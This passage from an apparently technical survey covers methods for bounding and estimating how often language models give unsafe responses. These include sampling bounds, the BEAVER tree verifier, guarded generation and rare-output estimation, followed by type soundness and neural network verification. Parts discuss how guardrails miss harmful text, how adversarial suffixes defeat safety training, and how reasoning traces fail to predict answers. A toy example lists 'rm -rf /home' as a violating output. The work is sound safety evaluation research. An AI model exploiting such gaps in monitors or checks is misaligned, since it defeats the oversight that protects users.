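$$1 - \left(\frac{a}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For 10,000 clean responses and 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05 and the bound is $1 - 0.025^{1/10000}$, or about 0.00037. Here, 95% confidence means that if many people ran this test, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability, though any single interval could be wrong.

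A rate of 0.00037 would mean about 370,000 unsafe responses in a billion queries. The true number may be far lower, but 10,000 clean samples aren't enough to establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion clean samples. The bound applies only to the prompt or mix of prompts that the testers sampled from.

Many evaluations draw only one response per prompt, which can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around the safety training. For each request, they took one greedy response and then sampled 10,000 more. They used an automated judge to identify the harmful responses.

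| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B did best of the five models, producing no harmful responses in testing for 82% of requests. By the bound calculated above, each of those requests could still lead to a harmful response up to about once in 2,700 attempts.

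### Searching the tree of responses

Wadhwa and colleagues built a verifier, BEAVER, to bound $P$, the probability that a model's finished response to a given prompt passes the oracle. BEAVER avoids random error by using the exact probabilities that the model computes. It builds a tree of partial responses to the prompt, in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

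1. Start with the empty response, which has a probability of 1 and is unresolved.
2. Select the most probable unresolved response.
3. If it is unfinished, run the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and replace the response with its continuations. If it is finished, apply the oracle and record the response as acceptable or violating.
4. Repeat until no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of network runs is used up.

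The probabilities at the ends of the branches always add up to 1. An unresolved branch might turn out entirely acceptable or entirely violating, so

$$\text{total probability of acceptable responses} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{total probability of violating responses}.$$

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. The oracle rejects any response that contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes access rights, or the location of the list of user accounts. The tolerance is 0.08. The first run of the network gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` 0.05 each, and an empty response 0.03. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

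| Selected response | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` … | 0.60 | Splits into `ls -la` … (0.36), finished `ls` (0.18) and `ls -R` … (0.06) | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la` … | 0.36 | Splits into finished `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls -la .` … (0.06) | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | Acceptable | 0.30 | 1 |
| `ls`, finished | 0.18 | Acceptable | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo` … | 0.15 | Splits into `echo ~` … (0.10) and finished `echo` (0.05) | 0.48 | 1 |
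| `rm` … | 0.12 | Splits into `rm -rf` … (0.10) and finished `rm` (0.02) | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~` … | 0.10 | Always finishes here (0.10) | 0.48 | 1 |
| `rm -rf` … | 0.10 | Splits into `rm -rf /home` … (0.09) and finished `rm -rf` (0.01) | 0.48 | 1 |
| `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | Acceptable | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` … | 0.09 | Always finishes here (0.09) | 0.58 | 1 |
| `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | Violating | 0.58 | 0.91 |

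No unresolved response now has a probability above 0.06, so the verifier stops after eight runs of the network. It has proved that $P$ lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of everything still unresolved.

No continuation can remove `rm` or `chmod` from a response, so the verifier can record both branches as violating as soon as they appear. This lowers the upper bound to $1 - 0.12 - 0.05 = 0.83$ and saves three runs.

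Expanding the most probable partial response first is the best possible order, because a continuation is never more probable than the text it continues. To reach a given tolerance, any method that expands one partial response per run must expand every partial response more probable than that tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

Real vocabularies are too large for the verifier to keep every branch, so it discards the least likely continuations and counts their probability as unresolved. This loosens the bounds but keeps them correct.

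### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, each prompt lists five people's email addresses, and the model has to give a sixth person's. The code prompts stop just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and in the toxicity task the model has to finish a sentence. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Every prompt also contained adversarial instructions, such as a request to use swear words, so the results don't reflect ordinary use.

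A prompt is *risky* if the upper bound on $P$ is below 0.9, which proves that the oracle rejects more than 10% of the model's responses. It is *safe* if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and *open* otherwise. The table shows the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
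| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task don't reliably predict its results on another. For example, Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but about as many as most of the other models for code.

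On toxicity, BEAVER certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with less than a quarter as many runs of the network. On code, it certified risk in 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two gave almost the same results, but sampling took 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

The factor of 7.6 needs careful interpretation because the sampling verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn, rather than counting violations as a Clopper-Pearson test would. A toxic sentence can continue in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, so this total grows very slowly. BEAVER can rule out every continuation at the first toxic word.

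Sampling responses and counting the toxic ones would also work well on many of these prompts. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for 78 full-length responses. If half of them were toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put the rate above 35% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage is that its verdicts don't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

Wadhwa and colleagues also use the Clopper-Pearson method, but to generalise from the 300 prompts to the thousands of similar ones they could have drawn. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky. The equivalent lower limit for code is 27%, and for toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The method gives no useful upper limit, because an open prompt may be risky too.

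### How much "safe" allows

A safe verdict means the model gives an acceptable response to one prompt with a probability of at least 0.9. If a million people sent that prompt, up to 100,000 could get an unacceptable one. The verdict holds only for one oracle and for sampling at temperature 1. It covers only the first 32 tokens, so a response that turns toxic at the 33rd doesn't count as a violation.

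Raising the threshold from 0.9 to a value such as 0.999999 would make the verdict much more meaningful, but BEAVER can rarely tighten its bounds enough to reach it. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplies the number of runs by five to seven. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of runs per prompt from 82 to 4,068 but narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.27 to 0.18.

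The gap is much smaller when few responses are likely. On privacy, it averaged at most 0.043 for each model after no more than about 26 runs, because a model that outputs an email address can write it in only a few ways.

Well-behaved models can be especially hard to certify because a refusal can be phrased in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long to explore as a tree, so they sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of 10 prompts and bounded only the answers. On toxicity, one model decided to refuse in 301 of its 500 pieces of reasoning. BEAVER certified one of the resulting answers safe and nine risky, and left the other 291 open, mostly because each wording of the refusal was too improbable to resolve.

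Reading the reasoning was not a reliable substitute for checking the answer. When the same model drafted code in its reasoning that passed the oracle, its answer was still certifiably risky in 49% of cases. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, and the answer then added it.

### Lower bounds on harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree only for harmful responses. They first average the model's internal activations over sample harmful responses and, separately, over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. Their algorithm prioritizes branches that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. Whenever the oracle flags a partial response, the algorithm adds that response's probability to a running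 total.

This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, provided that a flagged text stays harmful however it continues. A badly chosen direction makes the search less effective but doesn't make the bound wrong, because the probabilities still come from the original model.

One experiment tested Phi-4 on a request for dangerous information, with a list of three phrases as the oracle. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, the algorithm proved that the probability of a flagged response is at least $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced only about 12 responses, none of them flagged, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 0.264.

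A lower bound as small as $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ is not evidence of a practical risk, since at that rate a billion queries would almost certainly produce no flagged responses. A similar request to Llama 3.2 3B gave a more worrying bound of $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$, or an average of at least 425 flagged responses per billion queries.

The method can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot prove a model safe. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, for example, it returned a lower bound of zero, which may mean that flagged responses are extremely rare at that setting or that the search missed them.

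BEAVER's upper bound on the probability of an acceptable response also gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation, so the two methods can be compared. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the other algorithm and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models. On the toxicity task, it certified 6 and 20 prompts as risky for the two models, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. On the code task, it certified 12 and 13, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. The other algorithm certified no prompts as safe, because it doesn't add up the probabilities of acceptable responses.

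### Upper bounds for a guarded model

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) puts an upper bound on the risk of an unsafe response. It adds a *guardrail*, a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to be safe. The language model writes in short segments that usually end where a sentence or line ends, and the guardrail scores the text so far after each one. The language model can still generate unsafe text, but if the estimated risk is too high, the system deletes the latest segment and samples a new one.

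The bound comes from running the system on $N$ test prompts. The risk of a response is 1 minus the guardrail's probability that it is safe, and $\hat{R}$ is the average risk in the test. One of the two formulas that Kang and colleagues use looks for the number $b$ above $\hat{R}$ that satisfies

$$\hat{R}\,\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{b} + (1-\hat{R})\,\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-b} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, the true average risk is at most $b$. If the average risk in 1,000 tests is 5% and $\delta$ is 0.05, then $b$ is about 6.9%. If the average risk in the tests is zero, the first formula reduces to $b = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$, a one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson bound. For 10,000 tests and the same $\delta$, it gives 0.0003. The second formula uses the binomial distribution, and the system reports the smaller of the two results.

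The guarantee holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and the guardrail reliably identifies harmful responses. A new kind of attack breaks the first condition, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. When the same guardrail filters the text and measures the risk, a harmful response that it misses gets past the filter and also lowers the measured risk.

The formula also bounds only the average risk, which can be 1% even if a small group of prompts nearly always leads to harm.

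Kang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, strings optimised to defeat safety training. Every configuration certified for a risk of at most 10% had a risk below 10% in the tests. The same formulas apply to any way of generating text, including ordinary sampling from an unguarded model. The guarded system had the lowest bounds of the six methods compared.

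Another theorem concerns the guard's effect on the remaining text. It assumes that the guardrail rejects a whole response whenever it rejects part of it. According to the theorem, deleting and resampling segments then gives the same result as discarding every rejected response and starting again.

This appears to be wrong. Suppose half of responses begin with A and half with B, and the guardrail accepts both openings. It then rejects 90% of continuations after A and none after B. If we discard whole responses, about 9% of the remaining responses begin with A. If we resample only the rejected segment, 50% still begin with A. The error doesn't affect the risk bound, which comes from measuring the system's actual output.

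### Estimating very rare outputs

None of the methods above can easily show that a probability is below about one in a million. Several research groups instead try to estimate probabilities this small. Nazeri and colleagues point out that these estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

One approach is *importance sampling*. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe copy of a model by adding a vector to its activations, and sample responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the copy. If $p$ is the original model's probability for a response and $q$ is the copy's, the estimate is

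$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful response with a probability of 0.0001 and the copy gives it with a probability of 0.1. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful response in 500 attempts. In their experiments, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

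The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a single run. Suppose the original gives a second harmful response with a probability of 0.0005, and the copy gives it with a probability of 0.00001. In 99.5% of runs, 500 samples from the copy won't include it. The estimate will then be around 0.0001, although the true probability of harm is 0.0006.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how often a random prompt makes greedy decoding choose a particular token. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, small enough to run on more than four billion random prompts. This gave them nearly exact probabilities for tokens that appear between once in a billion and once in 100,000 prompts. They then tested whether other methods could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

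The importance sampling methods search for prompts that produce the token. Another method, which doesn't need to find any such prompts, splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into about four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can fail completely when suitable prompts are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find a prompt that produces a given hash, but we could easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

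These methods make different kinds of errors, and the difference matters for safety. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search-based methods often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had corrected the zeros using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

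Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a billion. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates could score better. Both studies cover only single tokens and small models.

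In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a small test of full-size Claude models to a large deployment. They measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output for each test prompt, then examined how the highest $p$ grows with the number of prompts. In their model, every tenfold increase in prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor.

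Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a behaviour with probability $p = 0.0003$, and the worst of 1,000 produces it with probability 0.018. Then $-\ln p$ has halved from about 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2 for 10,000 prompts and 1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.14 and 0.37. A behaviour that hardly ever appeared in testing would then be common for at least one prompt in deployment.

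For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed other wordings of the same information. The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers can adapt their prompts to the model's responses.

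## How type systems rule out errors and what carries over to networks

Even a tight bound on the probability of an unsafe response leaves some risk. Type checkers for programming languages give a stronger guarantee, because they analyze a program's text, usually within seconds, and rule out certain errors on every possible run. Part of this method carries over to networks, but ordinary types exclude very few unsafe outputs.

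### Programs that cannot go wrong

A *type* is a label for a kind of value, such as "whole number" or "truth value". Before a program runs, a type checker assigns types to its parts and rejects the program if the types don't fit together, for example if the program multiplies a number by a word.

*A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) introduced the theorem that makes such a check reliable. In the small language Milner studied, a program returns a special value called "wrong" for only two errors: using something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", and applying something that isn't a function. According to the theorem, a well-typed program never returns "wrong".

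The proof defines types by behaviour. A value has type $A \to B$ if it returns a result of type $B$ for every input of type $A$. The value "wrong" has no type. Milner shows for each construct in the language that if the parts of an expression have their assigned types, the whole expression does too. The result of a well-typed program therefore has a type, so it can't be "wrong".

Under this definition, a computation that runs forever has every type, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program finishes.

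Milner's checker was already part of the programming language ML, where it caught a significant proportion of programming errors. It also made programs faster, because checking types in advance means values don't have to carry type labels while the program runs.

### Progress and preservation

Milner described programs as mathematical functions, which made the proof hard to extend to features such as memory that a program can change. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, instead treated a running program as a text that changes step by step, and proved that every step keeps the program well typed. Robert Harper then simplified the argument into the two theorems that students learn today, *progress* and *preservation*, as Timany, Krebbers and colleagues explain in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024).

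Software Foundations' *Types*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents both theorems for a tiny language. It has the truth values `true` and `false` and the number `0`. The operation `succ` adds 1, so `succ 0` stands for 1, and `pred` subtracts 1 but leaves 0 unchanged. There is also a test for zero and an "if". A program runs by rewriting itself:

```
if iszero 0 then succ 0 else 0
if true then succ 0 else 0
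succ 0
```

Rewriting stops at `succ 0` because this is a *value*, meaning a finished number or truth value. The program `succ true` is not a value, but no rule can rewrite it, so it is *stuck*, which is this language's version of "wrong".

The checker uses three groups of rules:

- `true` and `false` have type Bool, and `0` has type Nat.
- If $t$ has type Nat, then `succ` $t$ and `pred` $t$ have type Nat, and `iszero` $t$ has type Bool.
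- If $t_1$ has type Bool, and $t_2$ and $t_3$ both have type $T$, then "if $t_1$ then $t_2$ else $t_3$" has type $T$.

Progress means that every well-typed program either is a value or can take a step. The proof starts with the shortest programs and works up, so for "if $t_1$ then $t_2$ else $t_3$" we can assume the theorem holds for the parts. The condition $t_1$ has type Bool. If it can take a step, so can the whole program. If it is a value, it must be `true` or `false`, because no number has type Bool, and the program can step to $t_2$ or $t_3$. The other operations are similar. For example, in `pred` $t$, either $t$ can take a step or it is a number, and `pred` has a rule for every number.

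Preservation means that when a well-typed program takes a step, the result has the same type. An "if" of type $T$ can step in three ways. It can become $t_2$ or $t_3$, which both have type $T$ by the typing rule, or its condition can change from $t_1$ to some $t_1'$. Since $t_1$ is a shorter program, we can assume that $t_1'$ still has type Bool, and then the typing rule gives the whole program type $T$ again.

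Progress guarantees that a well-typed program is either finished or can take a step. Preservation guarantees that the result of that step is also well typed, so progress applies again and the program never gets stuck. Being well typed is an invariant, like the robot's speed limit in the section on decidability. One proof of progress and preservation covers every program in the language, and checking that a particular program is well typed takes a single pass through its text.

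A single bad typing rule can make the theorem false. If the checker also accepted `0` as a Bool, then `if 0 then true else false` would pass the check, but no evaluation rule would apply to it.

### Harmless programs that fail the check

The program `if false then 0 else true` always returns `true`, but the checker rejects it because the two branches have different types. The checker doesn't work out which branch the program will take.

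In this tiny language, a checker could run each program, because every program finishes. That isn't possible in languages with loops and unlimited inputs. The University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011) explains that, for almost any error, no checker can always finish, reject every faulty program and accept every harmless one. Designers usually choose to reject some harmless programs, so a rejection, like "unknown" from a network verifier, doesn't prove that the error can occur.

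Some of the rejected programs are useful. Milner's example is a function that applies another function to both members of a pair. We might want to use it with `reverse` on a pair made up of a list of numbers and a list of words, but Milner's checker requires both lists to have the same type. The programmer can avoid the problem by writing a function that reverses the two lists directly.

The University of Washington summary has a very similar example and compares ML with Racket, which doesn't check types in advance. ML programmers can do anything that is possible in Racket by attaching explicit labels to their values, although writing everything this way would be painful.

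### A fixed list of errors

A well-typed program can still be incorrect. The same lecture summary includes a power function that adds where it should multiply. ML accepts the function, although it computes $2^3$ as $2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7$. The checker could detect the mistake only if it had a specification of what the function should compute. Most languages also don't check in advance for division by zero or for positions beyond the end of a list.

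The definition of the language determines what counts as an error. In the tiny language, `pred 0` returns 0. Suppose we delete this rule because 0 has no predecessor among the natural numbers. Then `pred 0` is still well typed but gets stuck, so progress fails. To restore progress, we must define an outcome for `pred 0` or give the checker a way to tell zero from other numbers.

### Refinement types and run-time checks

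A *refinement type* adds a condition to an ordinary type. For example, the type

$$\{\, n : \mathrm{Nat} \mid n > 0 \,\}$$

contains only the positive numbers. If `pred` accepts only this type, the checker has to prove that $n > 0$ wherever a program uses `pred`. An automated solver usually does this.

Refinement types can express much more than ordinary types. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) mentions a value that always lies between 0 and 1. TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, has no type more precise than "number" for this value. But more expressive types are harder to check, because the solver may need to reason about arbitrary arithmetic.

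A *run-time check* tests the condition just before the program performs the operation. For example, Racket labels every value with its type, and its division operation checks the labels. If a program attempts to divide 4 by the word "hi", it stops with an error message. In the terminology of the first section, the check blocks the faulty division but does not prevent the program from attempting it.

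Languages with type checkers also use run-time checks, as ML and Java do for list positions. Their soundness theorems allow a program to stop with an error message, so even a well-typed program can stop unexpectedly.

Earlier checks cause more false alarms. The University of Washington summary uses the expression 3/0 as an example. An editor could reject the zero as soon as it is typed, but the programmer may have been about to write 0.33. A checker that reads the finished program avoids this mistake, but may flag a division in a branch that never runs. A run-time check is exact, but it happens when the program is already in use.

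### Unsafe code and unsound languages

Most safe languages let programmers switch off some of the checks. OCaml has an unchecked *cast*, an instruction to treat a value as if it had a different type. Rust has blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can use operations that may violate the guarantees about memory, according to the *Unsafety* page of Rust's reference manual. Timany and colleagues point out that progress and preservation do not cover programs with such features. For example, if we add a cast to the tiny language that makes the checker treat any value as a Bool, `if cast 0 then true else false` passes the checker and then gets stuck.

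Some languages are unsound by design. In TypeScript, if `xs` is a list of three numbers, `xs[3]` has the type "number". List positions start at 0, so `xs[3]` refers to a fourth element that doesn't exist, and its value at run time is `undefined`, which isn't a number. The official documentation page *Soundness* explains that TypeScript has to support all existing JavaScript code, so its designers tend to put simplicity and usability first.

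Languages can also be unsound by accident. Effective TypeScript recalls that two researchers discovered in 2016 that Java had become unsound.

Timany and colleagues recommend returning to Milner's definition of types by behaviour. Under this definition, if someone proves separately that a piece of unsafe code behaves as its type requires, well-typed programs can use it without losing their guarantee. Researchers have used this approach to give a machine-checked proof that a significant subset of Rust is sound.

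A network inside a larger program is much like an unsafe block, because the language's own rules can't establish what it does, but a separate proof might.

### What a type alone can exclude

Some types exclude outputs without listing them. In *Formal Parametric Polymorphism*, Abadi, Cardelli and Curien call a function *parametric* if its behaviour doesn't depend on the type of data it receives. A parametric function that turns a list of $\alpha$'s into a list of $\alpha$'s, where $\alpha$ can be any type, can't inspect the elements or make new ones, because it has no information about what they are. It can only rearrange, repeat or drop them. If it receives a list of five email addresses, it can't return an address that wasn't in that list.

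The proof uses the fact that if every $\alpha$ that goes into a parametric function has some property, so does every $\alpha$ that comes out. This holds for any property, including "is in the input list", so every element of the output must be in the input list. Philip Wadler called such results "theorems for free" in 1989 because they follow from the program's type alone.

The type doesn't guarantee that the function is useful, since a function that always returns an empty list also has this type. The theorem also fails in a language like Racket, where a function can test whether an element is a number and, if so, return 0 instead.

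Progress and preservation aren't enough to guarantee this kind of protection. Timany and colleagues show this with a module that hands out tickets numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The module keeps the next number in a private counter and accepts a ticket if its number is below the counter. Code outside the module can't change the counter, so every genuine ticket passes.

They then add an instruction called `gremlin`, which may reset any stored number to 0. A reset number is still a number, so `gremlin` never makes a program stuck or changes a type. But if it resets the counter after the module has issued ticket 0, the module checks that ticket by testing whether $0 < 0$ and wrongly rejects it. Java's *reflection* feature also lets programs modify private data, and before version 9 there was no way to prevent this.

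*Noninterference* is a related guarantee for secrets. A program with a public input $p$ and a secret input $s$ has this property if changing the secret never changes the public output:

$$f(p, s) = f(p, s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'.$$

A type system can enforce this by labelling every variable as secret or public and rejecting programs that copy a secret value into a public variable. It also has to reject indirect leaks. For example, "if the secret is 7, print 1, otherwise print 0" never copies the secret but still reveals whether it is 7.

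A program that satisfies noninterference can still output the secret by chance. Suppose someone picks a four-digit PIN at random and the program receives no information about it. Any four-digit number the program prints matches the PIN with a probability of 1 in 10,000. For a random 128-bit key, the probability is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

This bound also holds for every neural network, whatever its weights and decoding rule, as long as no information about the secret reached the network through training data, prompts or tools. It is far lower than any bound testers could establish by sampling responses, and proving it requires no analysis of the weights.

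But it covers only secrets that are hard to guess. If a company forms all its email addresses from employees' names, a model can work out an address it has never seen. Similarly, leaving a dangerous recipe out of the training data guarantees little if the model can derive it from the chemistry that remains.

### Bound propagation as type checking

The verification question from the first section has the same form as Milner's definition of a function type. If we treat the permitted inputs $X$ as the input type and all outputs outside the unsafe set $S$ as the output type, verifying the network means proving that it has the type "from $X$ to not-$S$".

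Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, make this point about robustness. A network $f$ is robust around an input $\hat{x}$ if

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x,$$

so small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. They describe this as a refinement of the network's ordinary type, which records only how many numbers go in and come out.

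Bound propagation assigns a region to each layer much as a checker assigns a type to each part of a program. Consider the network $\max(0, 2x + 1)$ again, with inputs from 0 to 1. Two rules are enough:

- If $x$ lies in $[l, u]$, then $2x + 1$ lies in $[2l + 1,\ 2u + 1]$.
- If $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, then $\max(0, z)$ lies in $[\max(0, l),\ \max(0, u)]$.

The first rule gives $[1, 3]$ for the weighted sum, and the second gives $[1, 3]$ for the output. As in Milner's proof, we prove each rule correct once, and the result then holds for every network made from these parts.

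Type checking and interval analysis reject harmless cases for similar reasons. A type checker examines each branch of `if false then 0 else true` separately, regardless of which one the condition selects. Interval analysis bounds two ReLUs separately, even if they can never both be positive.

Certified training is comparable to writing code that will pass a type checker, but the trade-off is usually worse. A programmer using the language ML can rewrite a rejected program without changing its behaviour, whereas image classifiers lost accuracy when they were trained to be provable.

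### Where the comparison fails

| | Type-checked program | Verified network |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | A fixed list in the language definition | Any set of outputs that someone can define precisely |
| Source of the types | The programmer writes them or the checker infers them from the code | The verifier calculates a region for each layer |
| Cost of a check | Usually seconds | Exponential in the worst case if the verifier is complete |
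| After a change | If a part keeps its type, the rest needs no new check | Retraining requires a new proof for the network |

The biggest difference is that ordinary types hardly restrict what a network does. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers and returns five. Every possible setting of its 13,000 weights has this type, including settings that always recommend flying straight ahead, so a type checker can't detect bad advice. It can still detect a layer that expects the wrong number of inputs.

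Progress also helps little here, because a network never gets stuck. If its output is "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, it has still returned five valid numbers. In the tiny language, the equivalent task is to prove that a program never returns 3. The type Nat can't express this, so we would need a refinement type, and the checker would have to prove facts about the program's arithmetic.

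A programmer's code also contains evidence that a checker can use. Milner's main example is `map`, which applies a function to every element of a list. Its code makes sense only if the elements are of the type the function accepts, and the checker can infer this from the text. Nobody decides what the numbers in a network's middle layers should mean, so the verifier has no intended type to confirm, and the regions it calculates may become too loose to be useful.

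In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues encountered a related problem with *proof assistants*, programs in which people write proofs for a computer to check. Such proofs usually break a system into parts with clear purposes, which doesn't work well for networks. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

Type systems are hard to apply to language models mainly because harmfulness depends on what a text means. The designers of a programming language can decide that adding a number to a truth value has no result, but English has no rule that makes harmful sentences invalid, and every response, safe or not, has the type "text". A refinement type could exclude some texts, but it would need an exact test for them, and researchers have only imperfect tests for harmful advice.

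### Typed specifications and the embedding gap

In 2020, Wen Kokke and colleagues applied refinement types to neural networks using the languages F* and Liquid Haskell. A programmer could state a property such as robustness as part of a network's type. But the general-purpose solvers behind these languages were too slow for networks of realistic size. More recent projects leave the proof to specialised verifiers and use types to make sure the specification is right.

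Users could easily make mistakes in VNN-LIB 1.0, the verification contest's standard specification format. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property written in one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier. Users also had to negate their properties by hand, because verifiers search for counterexamples. The format had no formally defined meaning, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly.

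A further problem is that people describe safety in real-world terms, while a network works with rescaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two the *embedding gap*. Let $e$ be the function that converts a real situation into input numbers, $f$ the network, and $u$ the function that converts its outputs back. They divide the safety proof for a system into three parts:

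1. The whole system is safe if its controller has a certain real-world property $\Phi$.
2. If a network has a numerical property $\Xi$, then the controller made of $e$, the network and $u$ has property $\Phi$.
3. The trained network $f$ has property $\Xi$.

People can prove the first part in a proof assistant and the third with a network verifier, but neither tool is well suited to the second. The Vehicle language is meant to close this gap.

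Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and its speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current reading $s_1$ and the previous reading $s_0$, and returns a change $c$ in the car's sideways speed. The required property $\Phi$ is

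$$|c + 2s_1 - s_0| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |s_0| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s_1| \le 3.25.$$

We can check that this keeps the car on the road. If neither the steering nor the wind changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last. From positions $y_0$ and $y_1$, it would therefore reach $2y_1 - y_0$. The controller adds $c$, and the wind adds at most 1. Using sensor readings in place of the true positions changes $2y_1 - y_0$ by at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The next position is therefore less than

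$$1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$$

metres from the centre, which is the edge of the road. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a proof assistant.

The network doesn't receive metres. The function $e$ rescales readings from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1, so $s = 8x - 4$, and the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the rescaled current and previous readings and $y$ is the network's output, one kind of violation is

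$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \le 2.75.$$

Few people would recognise this as a statement about a road. If an engineer wrote it by hand and got the scale wrong, the verifier might correctly prove a property that doesn't keep the car on the road. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the property in metres along with the definition of $e$, and the compiler derives the inequalities for the verifier. The compiler also produces a training objective and a statement for Agda from the same text.

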